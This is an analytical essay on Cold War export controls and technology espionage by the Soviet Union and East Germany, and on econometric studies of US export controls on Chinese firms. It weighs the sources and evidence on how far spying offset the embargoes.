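By 1970 the Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons but was far behind the West in computers and microelectronics. Western governments restricted the sale of both, and Soviet agencies spent heavily to get them anyway. In 1981 an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, began passing internal reports on this effort to France. The reports, known as the Farewell papers, contain the Soviets' own count of what they obtained.

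### What the West agreed not to sell

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, around the beginning of 1950 to decide together which goods to withhold from communist countries. By the early 1980s its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European states (CIA, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, 1982). CoCom kept a list of embargoed products and technical data. Members could veto one another's proposed sales of listed items (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024). The difficult items were dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, such as a computer that can schedule a factory's work or help design a warhead.

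The embargo still allowed a great deal of trade. A US intelligence estimate of November 1984, since released by the National Archives, put Soviet purchases of Western machinery and technology since 1970 at $50 billion. Some of these purchases had military value. In the 1970s an American firm legally sold the Soviets machines for grinding small precision bearings, and a few of these machines could supply all the good bearings that Soviet missile designers needed.

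Embargoed goods also reached the Soviet Union because neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden did not belong to CoCom, and customs officers rarely opened goods passing through a free zone. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one point used more than 75 firms to buy equipment for the Soviet Union. In late 1983 he tried to send it seven large VAX computers, useful for designing chips, through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

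### The shopping lists

Soviet collectors worked from lists drawn up by the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development. The Commission gathered requests for Western hardware and documents from designers in twelve industrial ministries and turned them into "requirements", which named the item, the agency that should obtain it and the most it could spend. One requirement from the late 1970s asked the KGB for memory components for cruise missile computers, at up to 170,000 rubles. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, gives these details and reports that the Commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for such items.

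Directorate T, the KGB's unit for scientific and technical espionage, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in its field arm, Line X, typically posing as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. The East European services helped too, including East Germany's, whose spying Glitz and Meyersson studied.

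These agencies mostly sought single samples and blueprints to copy. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran a second programme with the intelligence services to buy equipment in quantity, often illegally and through traders like Mueller. This programme obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about ten years.

The white paper was meant to persuade as well as inform. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) shows that Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, mailed the paper to contacts in the Senate and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The officials who wrote it wanted the West to guard its technology better, so they had a reason to make the Soviet programme look formidable.

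### Détente and the computer rule of 1974

The main insider account of these years is *Duping the Soviets*, by Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology transfer for the National Security Council. According to Weiss, the Soviet leadership created Directorate T in 1970 because it knew how far the country lagged in technology. Weiss led the study behind the American computer rule of 1974 and proposed part of the response to the Farewell papers, so much of his article praises policies he helped to make.

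The West had not recently tightened its controls when the KGB created Directorate T, which Oleson notes was an upgrade of a department dating from 1963. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* traces a steady growth in the Military-Industrial Commission's collection to the late 1960s. The CIA found that the Soviet Union had given high priority to acquiring Western technology since at least the 1930s, well before CoCom existed. The embargo did not start Soviet spying, though it may have made spying more attractive.

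Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, gave Directorate T much better access. From 1972 Soviet specialists came to the United States to visit firms and laboratories, and Line X put its own people in the delegations. In one agricultural delegation of about 100, roughly a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Oleson quotes a figure of at least 77 KGB agents in American companies and laboratories by 1975.

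President Nixon wanted to know which computers the United States could prudently sell. In March 1974 he approved the recommendations of Weiss's study in *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) (NSDM 247). The memorandum raised the limit for the easiest kind of licence from a processing rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. Officials would review more powerful machines case by case and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The know-how and equipment for making computers remained restricted.

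Weiss describes the memorandum as a ban on exporting the largest computers. In his view, it left Soviet engineers to design their own with the help of whatever Line X could steal. The memorandum's text is less absolute, but a case-by-case review could amount to a ban on the largest computers, which governments used for codebreaking and nuclear weapons calculations.

Espionage supplied what the Soviets couldn't buy, but NSDM 247 probably did little to increase it. The KGB's Directorate T was already four years old when the memorandum was issued in 1974. In the mid-1970s the KGB was told to get technical documents on the IBM 370, a mainframe computer whose design Soviet engineers copied for their own Ryad series. But the United States had restricted that kind of know-how before 1974 too. Weiss's study had also concluded that the Soviets could not afford to import many computers, so even without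 controls they would have bought a few powerful machines and had to steal or build the rest.

The Soviets found no substitute for the largest machines. The 1984 intelligence estimate found that they had no supercomputer in the class of the American Cray-1, or even of the Illiac IV, which the Americans had already retired. The Soviet Elbrus project was struggling with reliability and production. According to Weiss, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design. Spying and domestic development therefore offset almost none of the embargo's effect on supercomputers for at least ten years. Supercomputers are unusually easy to control because only a few exist and each is very expensive.

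Silicon was much harder to control. Before 1980 the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of the high-purity silicon needed for chips. The white paper reports that after Western governments restricted the sales, the Soviets kept acquiring it through illegal trade. It gives no quantities for these purchases, which could have replaced anywhere from a modest share to nearly all of the lost legal supply. The Soviets also adapted their espionage when the West tightened its embargo after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The 1984 estimate found that Moscow then made more use of the East European intelligence services.

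### What the Farewell papers recorded

The papers came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer who had served in Paris in the 1960s and liked France. He later worked at Directorate T's headquarters, where he evaluated what Line X sent home. Over about a year starting in 1981, he passed thousands of documents to the French, who code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Around January 1982, Vetrov stabbed a fellow officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigation exposed his spying. The Soviets executed him in 1983.

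*Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, published by the US National Academies in 1987, presents the findings of a panel that reviewed the published and secret evidence. In the five-year plan for 1976 to 1980, the Soviets fully met more than 3,500 collection requirements, about half of the total. The Military-Industrial Commission expected to meet more than 5,000 in the plan for 1981 to 1985. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items they acquired in the West were under export control. That share was "apparently much the same" in both periods, although Western controls were looser in the first.

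The panel warned that the officials who wrote the Soviet reports may have exaggerated their success to please their superiors. The success rate also varies between accounts. The white paper reports that the Soviets met about a third of requirements each year in the early 1980s, which is consistent with meeting half over five years if the Commission carried unmet requests forward. Weiss reports that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. He may have used a different document, or he may have confused the success rate with a similar figure in the white paper, the 60 to 70% share of fulfilled requirements supplied by the Soviet and East European intelligence services.

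### What the steady 70% can show

The white paper's 70% figure covers only the acquisitions that the Soviets considered most significant for their military research. These acquisitions satisfied 5 to 10% of the 3,500 requirements, or 175 to 350 of them. The figure includes classified material as well as export-controlled goods. The white paper gives a single figure for both plans together, so the claim that the share held steady rests on the panel's reading of evidence, some of it secret.

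The share was much lower for the collection as a whole. Of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year, about 90% were unclassified, and 10 to 20% of those were controlled in some way, such as by company secrecy or export rules. Together with the 10,000 classified documents, that makes 19,000 to 28,000 restricted documents a year, or 19 to 28% of the total.

The 70% share shows that controls and secrecy did not stop the Soviets from getting many of the restricted things they wanted most. But a steady share can't show whether tightening the controls made a difference. Suppose collectors obtain 100 items, 70 of them controlled, and governments then add ten of the other 30 to the list. If the collectors still get everything, the controlled share rises to 80%. If they still get the 20 uncontrolled items but the share stays at 70%, they are getting only about 47 of the 80 controlled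 ones. The share would also stay at 70% if governments had added only goods the collectors never wanted, in which case the tightening had no effect.

The number of requirements met rose 43%, from 3,500 to 5,000, so a collapse in collection is unlikely. But the white paper also reports that the list of requirements was growing by about 15% a year, a rate that would double it in five years. If so, the Soviets were getting more each year while falling further behind what they wanted. Tighter controls could explain that gap, but so could designers asking for more because collection was working well.

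A bigger problem is that Vetrov's arrest ended his reports early in the 1981 to 1985 plan, before much of the tightening had happened. Any Soviet figures he supplied for that plan therefore describe its beginning. The United States strengthened its export controls and counterintelligence after a report to Congress in 1982, and the panel wrote in 1987 that it was too early to assess the recent changes in controls.

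The panel also ranked espionage as the most valuable Soviet channel for acquiring technology, ahead of illegal trade. Export controls do little against a spy who photographs a radar manual, so the panel thought people were wrong to respond to these losses with stricter rules for exporters. The losses called for tighter security and better counterintelligence.

### Why so much collection did not close the gap

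The panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. The white paper is more alarming on microelectronics, reporting that Western equipment had helped cut the gap from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Later evidence fits the panel's view better. Four years later, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) still found a lag of at least 5 to 10 years in most key technologies. US officials rated their country ahead in 15 of 20 military technology areas in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, although the Soviets now led in two.

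Copying chips was of limited use because a finished chip reveals little about how to manufacture it. American companies that set up factories abroad needed a long time to match their own products, even with all the plans and equipment, while Soviet engineers had to work from samples. They copied simpler chips, including an Intel processor whose part number they also imitated, but newer chips were harder to copy because they had hundreds of thousands of connections to trace. Western analysts often estimated that only 5 to 10% of the chips from major Soviet military producers worked.

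The Soviet system made this worse. Factory managers ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their production quotas. Secrecy kept institutes from learning what others had already done. Weapons designers usually settled on the technology for a new system before development began, so an important acquisition typically took 5 to 10 years to appear in a weapon, and by then the West had newer technology. The panel suggested that relying on outdated Western equipment may even have widened the lag, particularly in computing.

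It seems unlikely that a tighter embargo would have helped the Soviets by forcing them to do their own research, because the quotas and secrecy that made copying difficult also held back original work. Although the Soviets had invested heavily in research for decades, the white paper still projected that they would depend on Western technology through the 1990s. Building at home therefore probably offset little of the embargo's effect.

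Stolen technology was more useful in weapons, where the military got first pick of good engineers and materials. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them five years and 35 million rubles in developing their own fighter radars. Engineers who already knew the field could use a stolen design quickly, as with plutonium bombs. A few machine tools could also make a big difference if they removed a production bottleneck, as the bearing grinders did.

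The programme's financial returns were less impressive. The white paper puts the research costs saved from 1976 to 1980 at 1.4 billion rubles. The Commission's fund of half a billion a year would have come to about 2.5 billion over the same five years if fully spent. The savings figure excludes capital costs and the military value of getting a weapon sooner, so the programme may still have been worth it to the Soviet leadership. But these figures don't support the idea that the Soviets got Western technology almost for free.

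### What the expulsions achieved

Vetrov had named more than 200 Line X officers in the West. The CIA shared the information with NATO governments, and Weiss reports that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or compromised. In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets, though not all because of Vetrov. France expelled 47 of them, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

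Weiss calls this a "mortal blow" from which Soviet technology collection would not recover. He may be right about Line X in Europe, since 200 officers would be two-thirds of its strength abroad. But they would be only about 11% of the 1,800 officers that Line X and the GRU together had abroad. The GRU had been meeting two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several of the most important weapons ministries, and Weiss concedes that some military intelligence officers escaped.

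The National Academies' second panel found that Soviet collection had continued unabated from 1985 to 1990. By 1990, illegal trade and legal purchases in third countries accounted for most successful acquisitions. The panel explained this shift mainly by the fact that more countries now made advanced equipment and the Soviets were losing their East European partners. The loss of Line X officers may also have contributed. Some of the most damaging losses of technology had never depended on Line X. Within about a year of the expulsions, Japan's Toshiba Machine Company illegally sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The Soviets used them to make quieter propellers, which made their submarines harder to track.

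Weiss also claims that the United States sabotaged what was left of the collection effort. In January 1982 he suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the agency use Vetrov's lists to supply Line X with products that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, rigged chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines in a gas pipeline, and bad plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. He argued that the plan would be useful even if the Soviets found out, because they would start to doubt everything they stole. That reaction is plausible, given how carefully Soviet physicists had checked the stolen bomb design.

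How much of this happened is in dispute. Former Soviet officials have denied the best-known story, that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian pipeline. Oleson repeats many of the claims, but several of his sources knew Weiss or drew on his writings. At least one claim looks wrong. Weiss writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, but the 1984 intelligence estimate describes it as a modified copy of the actual American shuttle, with NASA's unclassified reports as a major source. Oleson adds that the Soviet shuttle never flew, but it made one flight, without a crew, in 1988.

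## East Germany: industrial spying and the attempt to build its own chips

Economists have been able to estimate what industrial spying did for East Germany's factories, whereas the Soviet count of met requirements covers only what collectors brought home. East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged its technical reports in a database, and Glitz and Meyersson used it to compare East German industries with the same industries in West Germany. The *American Economic Review* published the final version of their study in 2020.

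### The Stasi's technical spies

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, ran most of its foreign spying through a branch that Markus Wolf led from 1952 to 1986. The branch's Sector for Science and Technology had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. One of its departments collected material on electronics, another on energy, chemistry and biology, and another on machinery and embargoed goods. A separate department evaluated the material.

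A typical source was a mid-ranking engineer at a Western company. The database identifies 2,968 informants, half of whom delivered about four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989. East German companies could submit wish lists, much as Soviet weapons designers did. The optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena worked so closely with the Stasi that it had a Stasi office on its premises.

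The yearly totals are a rough guide to whether the Western embargo was driving the spying. Glitz and Meyersson show that the number of items the Stasi collected fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then climbed to 15,658 in 1988. The start of the climb coincided with the tightening of the embargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. But the Stasi collected more in 1971, during détente, than in any later year until 1987. The steepest rise came in 1987 and 1988, when East German companies were ordering material for a new generation of memory chips. The embargo may explain part of the increase, but the chip programme probably explains a good deal of it too.

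### From stolen reports to productivity

The database holds 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, each described by a handful of keywords. To work out which industries an item could have helped, Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. An item with the keywords "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. They excluded about a fifth of the items because they matched no industry. Two-thirds of the rest concerned electronics and computers.

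The study measures the benefit in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Economists often write an industry's output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, α is the weight given to capital, and A is TFP. Suppose that output per worker grows by 10% and capital per worker by 6%, and that α is one third. The extra capital accounts for about 2 points of the growth, so TFP has risen by about 8%. A stolen process that lets the same people and machines produce more would show up as a rise in A.

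The study then estimates this equation for each industry over three-year periods from 1970 to 1989:

change in the productivity gap = ρ × stolen items + η × patent gap + θ × current productivity gap + industry effect + year effect + error

The equation's outcome is the change in the productivity gap over the next three years, where the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP. The equation counts stolen items from the previous three years, per million euros of East German output. A negative ρ means the gap narrowed after spies delivered more. The patent gap compares the two countries' patent applications and stands in for research spending, for which no consistent figures exist. The equation includes the current productivity gap because industries that are far behind tend to catch up anyway. The industry and year effects remove lasting differences between industries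 and changes that affected all of them at once. So ρ measures whether an industry did better than usual after an unusually large delivery of stolen information.

The results could be biased if the Stasi targeted industries that its government already expected to improve. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only differences in the flow of information that the Stasi had not planned. One version relied on informants who were already in place in 1970, since an engineer's job largely determined what he could steal later. Another used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. The researchers also tested whether the East German reports were linked to productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received the reports, and found no link for those countries taken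 together.

### What the spying was worth

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without industrial spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was 40% of the West German level, it would have been about 35% without the spying.

In the published appendix, one extra item per million euros of output was associated with a roughly 4 to 5% narrowing of the gap over the next three years. The estimate stays in that range under many different assumptions about the weight of capital and how fast machines wear out. The average industry received about 1.5 items per million euros of output over three years.

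Most of the benefit came from a few reports. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of its reports from one to five, and the 2.8% of graded reports that earned the top mark, "very valuable", had by far the largest effect on productivity. The grades were an imperfect guide, since in the study's 2017 draft some low-graded material also seemed to help, while material with the second-best grade made no clear difference. Still, a defender who stopped 90% of the reports could have achieved very little if the remainder included some of the best.

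The evidence favours a real gain, but its size is less certain than a figure like 13.3% suggests. The estimate is based on only sixteen industries. Glitz and Meyersson report in the appendix that the effect is clear when they divide the number of items by an industry's output, but not when they divide it by the number of workers or use the plain count. The effect is also smaller and statistically uncertain over five-year periods. The two versions based on old and departing informants give larger effects than the main one, but neither reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance under a test designed for small numbers of industries.

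Stolen items raised productivity most in industries where East Germany was close to the West German level, and electronics was not one of them. Averaged over the period, a West German electronics worker produced about seven times as much as an East German one, and the industry's gap in total factor productivity was the fourth largest of the 16 industries. A typical report therefore probably did the least good in the industry for which the Stasi collected the most.

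### What happened to East German research

The evidence that spying crowded out East German research comes from patents. In the published figures, industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patent applications over the next three years, roughly one fewer for every seven items. The estimate based on informants already in place in 1970 shows an even larger drop. Meyersson told a reporter that espionage seems to "eat up" investment in research and is "not a strategy to become a world leader," in an article republished by the security news site OODA Loop.

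Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though. An engineer who copies an IBM computer has nothing new to patent, however hard the copying was. So patent applications could fall even if laboratories stayed just as busy.

The 2017 draft simulated what would have happened if the West had caught East Germany's spies, by setting the flow of stolen information to zero and letting East German patenting rise in response. In the simulation, the extra research made up for roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. That share is a rough guide, because the published paper revised the draft's overall results. It may also be too high, because it assumes that more East German patents led to higher productivity. The draft's estimate of that link was statistically weak, and the main published estimates show no clear benefit from the patents either, so East Germany could have replaced stolen designs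 with its own inventions and still fallen further behind.

### The attempt to make memory chips

East Germany had benefited from copying mainframe computers. By 1970 its engineers had taken apart more than a dozen, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. By the late 1970s the ruling party had decided that microelectronics would revive the country's sluggish factories. But the country was deep in debt to the West, and the embargo blocked much of what it needed. According to *Out of Sight*, by the historian Jonathan Zatlin (2008), the party concluded that covert acquisition was the best way to build its own industry, so spying and domestic development were parts of one plan from the start.

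Gerhardt Ronneberger handled much of the buying. He was an electrical engineer who ran the electronics industry's foreign trade company and secretly worked for the Stasi. He used false labels, hidden lockers and Western businessmen attracted by the profits. To get an American laser-guided landing system, he had a West German buy an aircraft fitted with one and fly it to East Germany. Soviet specialists removed the system, and the owner flew the plane home and sold it.

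In 1985 Ronneberger persuaded Toshiba to supply equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips, for 25 million West German marks. Two years later the sale of Toshiba milling machines to the Soviet Union became a scandal, and Toshiba worried that this deal would come out too. It offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence. With Toshiba's representatives watching, Ronneberger broke up copies of the chip templates, made for the occasion, and dropped them in acid. East Germany kept the originals. Western enforcement had led Toshiba to offer a refund, but it presumably also ended the company's technical help, which had been generous.

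The next target was the 1-megabit chip. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples. During 1988 two informants, code-named Zelter and Joker, delivered a sample chip, information on manufacturing and the technology for the chip itself. According to the Stasi's records, these deliveries only "partly" met the request.

Even with the designs, East Germany had trouble manufacturing chips. The work needs extremely clean rooms, which the country struggled to build, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy kept interrupting production. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about four and a half years after West Germany did, and seven and a half years after American companies introduced them. It managed a 32-bit processor only in 1989, using information stolen from Intel.

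The costs were enormous. East Germany put 14 billion West German marks into microelectronics. Zatlin reports these figures for a single 256-kilobit chip:

| | East German marks |
|---|---|
| Cost of making it in East Germany, before hidden subsidies | more than 566 |
| Subsidised price to East German factories | 17 |
| Going rate in Western Europe | 18 to 54 |

Each East German chip cost between 10 and 31 times as much to make as a similar one cost to buy in Western Europe. The state covered nearly all of the difference so that its own factories would use the chips.

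Even the older 64-kilobit chips were a problem. In July 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated to buy 50,000 of them from a South Korean manufacturer, at about half the East German producer's price. The Koreans agreed to print an East German company's name on them. The purchase would help meet the production plan, but the colleague admitted during the talks that the main aim was to "save face before the Politburo", the party's leadership.

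### What the embargo added to the cost

Ronneberger paid 30 to 80% above the normal price for embargoed goods. In 1984 a camper van carrying nearly 16,000 smuggled chips caught fire outside a hotel in Erfurt, and the fire destroyed about 250,000 marks' worth of them.

Western arrests stopped shipments and also led East German officials to distrust the people who obtained goods for them. After West German police arrested an important supplier, Ronneberger found a replacement who delivered hard-to-get goods quickly. This made Ronneberger's case officer suspect a Western intelligence operation. The Stasi spent a year setting traps for the new supplier and found nothing, which only deepened the suspicion, and the officer barred Ronneberger from dealing with him. West German police had arrested Ronneberger in 1982 and held him for about seven months. He went back to buying chips, but his superiors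 kept watching him for signs that he had changed sides.

### Why historians call the programme a failure

Zatlin argues that Ronneberger's greatest successes made no difference, because East German industry could not turn what he obtained into competitive products. Chipmakers must master one generation before they can make the next, so stealing the newest design did not make up for the years of practice the country had missed.

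Kristie Macrakis, a historian who worked in the Stasi's files, reached a similar verdict in a 2008 book. She thought good science depends on openness, which high-tech espionage made impossible, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more money into stealing. In an earlier essay, she wrote that Stasi officers knew closing the gap with the West was an "illusionary goal". She did not deny the early successes, such as the copied IBM 360. In her account, the spying stopped producing such successes when the country turned to advanced chips, which required far more spying.

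Horst Vogel, who headed the Stasi's technical spying, estimated that it benefited the economy by around 300 million East German marks a year in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion a year by the end of the 1980s. The last chief of the foreign intelligence branch put its yearly operating budget at only 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Vogel's estimates far exceed that budget, but the budget cannot have covered all the embargoed equipment, let alone the chip factories, because the Toshiba deal alone cost nearly twice the West German mark portion.

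Glitz and Meyersson conclude that the programme was a success. Their 13.3% figure comes from comparing East Germany with a hypothetical East Germany that had no industrial spies, whereas the historians Zatlin and Macrakis compare it with the West, which it was trying to catch. East German electronics gained from spying but still lost ground. According to the published sector figures, the industry's TFP grew by about 5% in a typical three-year period, against 8% in West Germany. The 2017 draft estimated that the gap in electronics would have widened considerably more without the stolen information.

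The econometric result also covers far more than chips. When Glitz and Meyersson exclude electronics, their estimate of the effect on output per worker shrinks by about a third, and the remaining estimate is too imprecise to prove much by itself. Useful thefts in chemicals or machine building could have raised the average while the chip programme wasted money.

The study provides almost no evidence on Macrakis's claim that copying taught engineers to wait for Western designs. If this happened slowly over two decades, the equation would treat it as part of the industry's normal performance, because the industry effect absorbs anything that lasted throughout the period. The study can detect what happened within a few years of a delivery, so it could find a short-term gain even if the habit of copying did lasting harm.

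### How much of the embargo the spying cancelled

Nobody has measured how productive East Germany would have been with free access to Western technology, so the share of the embargo's damage that spying offset can only be calculated for assumed values. If the actual ratio of East German to West German productivity in 1989 is set at 100, it would have been 13.3% lower without spying, or 86.7. If free trade would have raised the ratio to 120, the embargo took away 33.3 points and spying recovered 13.3 of them, or 40% of the loss. If free trade would have raised it to 150, spying recovered 21%.

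Both percentages are probably too high, because they include spying that the Stasi would have done without an embargo. The 2017 draft also tested whether spying made up for blocked trade. If it did, spying should have helped most in the industries where East Germany's imports lagged furthest behind West Germany's, but the effect was about the same across industries.

The chip programme did little to offset the embargo during the 1980s, because its products came years late and cost too much. The embargo was also not the only reason East Germany spent the 14 billion marks. The ruling party wanted a microelectronics industry for its own reasons, and debt would have limited its purchases even in an open market. By 1985 East Germany could get simple memory chips from South Korea for half the domestic price, but it kept its own production lines running.

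## US controls on Chinese firms since 2007: what firm-level studies find

The East German study covered only sixteen industries. Researchers who study American export controls on China can compare thousands of firms, because the controls applied to some firms and products but not others. Their results still conflict: some find that Chinese firms responded by doing much more research, while others find no change or a drop in patents.

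### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm loses access to an American component, and its yearly research spending then rises from 10 million yuan to 16 million. Over the same years, a similar firm that kept its access goes from 10 million to 13 million. The first firm would probably have added 3 million anyway, as the second one did, so the method credits the control with only the other 3 million:

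effect = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

The comparison firms are a valid baseline only if they and the firms subject to the export control would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the control.

The method also misses any reaction that both groups share. Suppose news of the control alarmed the second firm too, and that alarm caused 2 million of its extra 3 million. Without the control, the increase would have been only 1 million, so the control's effect on the first firm is 5 million rather than 3 million. Likewise, if Beijing starts a national research programme in response to American controls and it helps both groups equally, the method does not count that help as an effect of the controls.

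### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In July 2006 the US Commerce Department proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses. After companies commented on the draft, officials reviewed each product's military usefulness, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 products and restricted the other 59 from June 2007. Exporters then needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product would be put to military use in China. Many American firms had trouble working out their customers' ties to the military and avoided any sale that looked risky.

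Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, followed about 10,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013. They compared firms that had imported at least one of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products but none of the restricted ones.

Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, and they did not make up the loss by buying more elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and the number of their employees named as inventors by 30.4%. Patents in the restricted technologies rose by 65.1% and patents in other fields by 41.6%, so the firms did more than try to copy what they had lost.

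These are increases from low levels. In a typical year before 2007, only 12% of the firms applied for a patent, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. Only about a third reported any research spending, and the statistical method gives a lot of weight to firms that go from no spending to some. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that if firms newly reporting research spent as much as a typical firm that already did some, they could account for about two-thirds of the 49.1% increase.

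The research spending result is also the least reliable. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar comparison firm, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rises in patents and inventors were. The restricted products were mostly electrical equipment and machinery, while the dropped ones included many optical and surgical instruments. If the Chinese government was giving electronics more support in those years for unrelated reasons, the study would attribute some of the effect of that support to the American rule.

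Liu and colleagues checked whether the firms were just patenting foreign inventions. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already publicly known in any country. Patent applications and grants both rose, so the firms were probably not copying published designs. The rise in grants is weaker evidence against espionage, because an examiner has no way to recognise a process stolen from another company's secret files.

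The largest increase in the study was among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, whose patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, from about one a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. Their other patents showed no clear rise. The data on who supplied whom come from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. Firms that had developed a good substitute by then were more likely to appear as suppliers, so the 361% figure may partly reflect which firms succeeded.

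Although the affected firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms. The study does not establish whether the new patents eventually made the firms more productive.

### The Entity List and research budgets

The 2007 rule restricted particular products, whereas the Entity List restricts particular firms' access to nearly all American goods and technology. Before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year, but since then it has added about 140 a year on average.

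In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They found that the American government tended to list firms that were more productive and received larger subsidies, so they matched each listed firm with an unlisted one that had been similar before the listing.

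The study found no significant change in a firm's research spending after the US added it to the list. The firm's total assets fell by about 6%, though a second method did not confirm this. Government subsidies rose by about 23%. The increase went to firms under the stricter licensing policy, in which American officials refuse applications by default. Firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, probably to prepare for tougher rules.

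These findings suggest a problem with earlier studies that reported more innovation among listed firms. Several of them measured research intensity, which is research spending divided by total assets. A company with 1,000 million yuan of assets that spends 60 million on research has an intensity of 6%. If its assets fall to 940 million and its research budget stays the same, the intensity rises to 6.4%, although it is doing no extra research. Hayakawa and Yang think falling assets may explain the earlier results.

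Even if a firm's research budget did not change, the state may have responded with a subsidy that prevented a cut listing would have caused. Hayakawa and Yang's main estimates also cover only the year a firm joined the list, with some results for the following year, and large research projects take longer than that to plan.

The best-known case is Huawei, the telecommunications company that the US added to the list in 2019. It is not in the sample because its shares do not trade on either exchange. According to figures that Hayakawa and Yang cite, its research spending rose 70% from 2015 to 2018, from 59.6 billion yuan to 101.5 billion, and 23% from 2019 to 2022, from 131.6 billion to 161.5 billion. Its research budget therefore kept growing under the sanctions, but more slowly than before. However, its revenue fell sharply, and the sanctions may have given it more reason to keep raising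 the budget despite that.

Newer work suggests that listed firms shrink much more than 6%. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 listed firms, including privately owned ones, through 2024. Over five years, listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Revenue was already down 35% after one year, whereas Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in income at publicly traded companies. Differences between the samples may help explain the gap. Private firms may have less access to state support, and much of the newer study's data comes from firms that seek international credit ratings and may depend more on foreign business.

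Albertson and colleagues found no effect on solvency, a firm's ability to pay its long-term debts. But they could study only firms that kept reporting their finances for at least three years after listing, which leaves out any that closed soon afterwards. They didn't measure research, but a firm that loses a third of its staff has fewer people to put on research unless it makes the cuts elsewhere.

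### Studies that find more research after listing

Other researchers find that listing stimulates innovation. In *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) studied publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022, nearly the same population and years as Hayakawa and Yang. They found that listing significantly increased patent applications and research input, mainly in firms with stronger competitors and higher production costs, which had more to lose from falling behind.

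An early draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, also finds more patents, and an extra 195 to 248 million yuan of research spending per listed company. Before any adjustment, listed companies in the sample spent an average of 684 million yuan a year on research, and other companies 199 million. If both budgets grew by 15%, listed companies would add about 103 million yuan and the others about 30 million, so a comparison in yuan can suggest that listing raised spending even if it had no effect. The draft adjusts for some differences between the firms, but this problem may remain.

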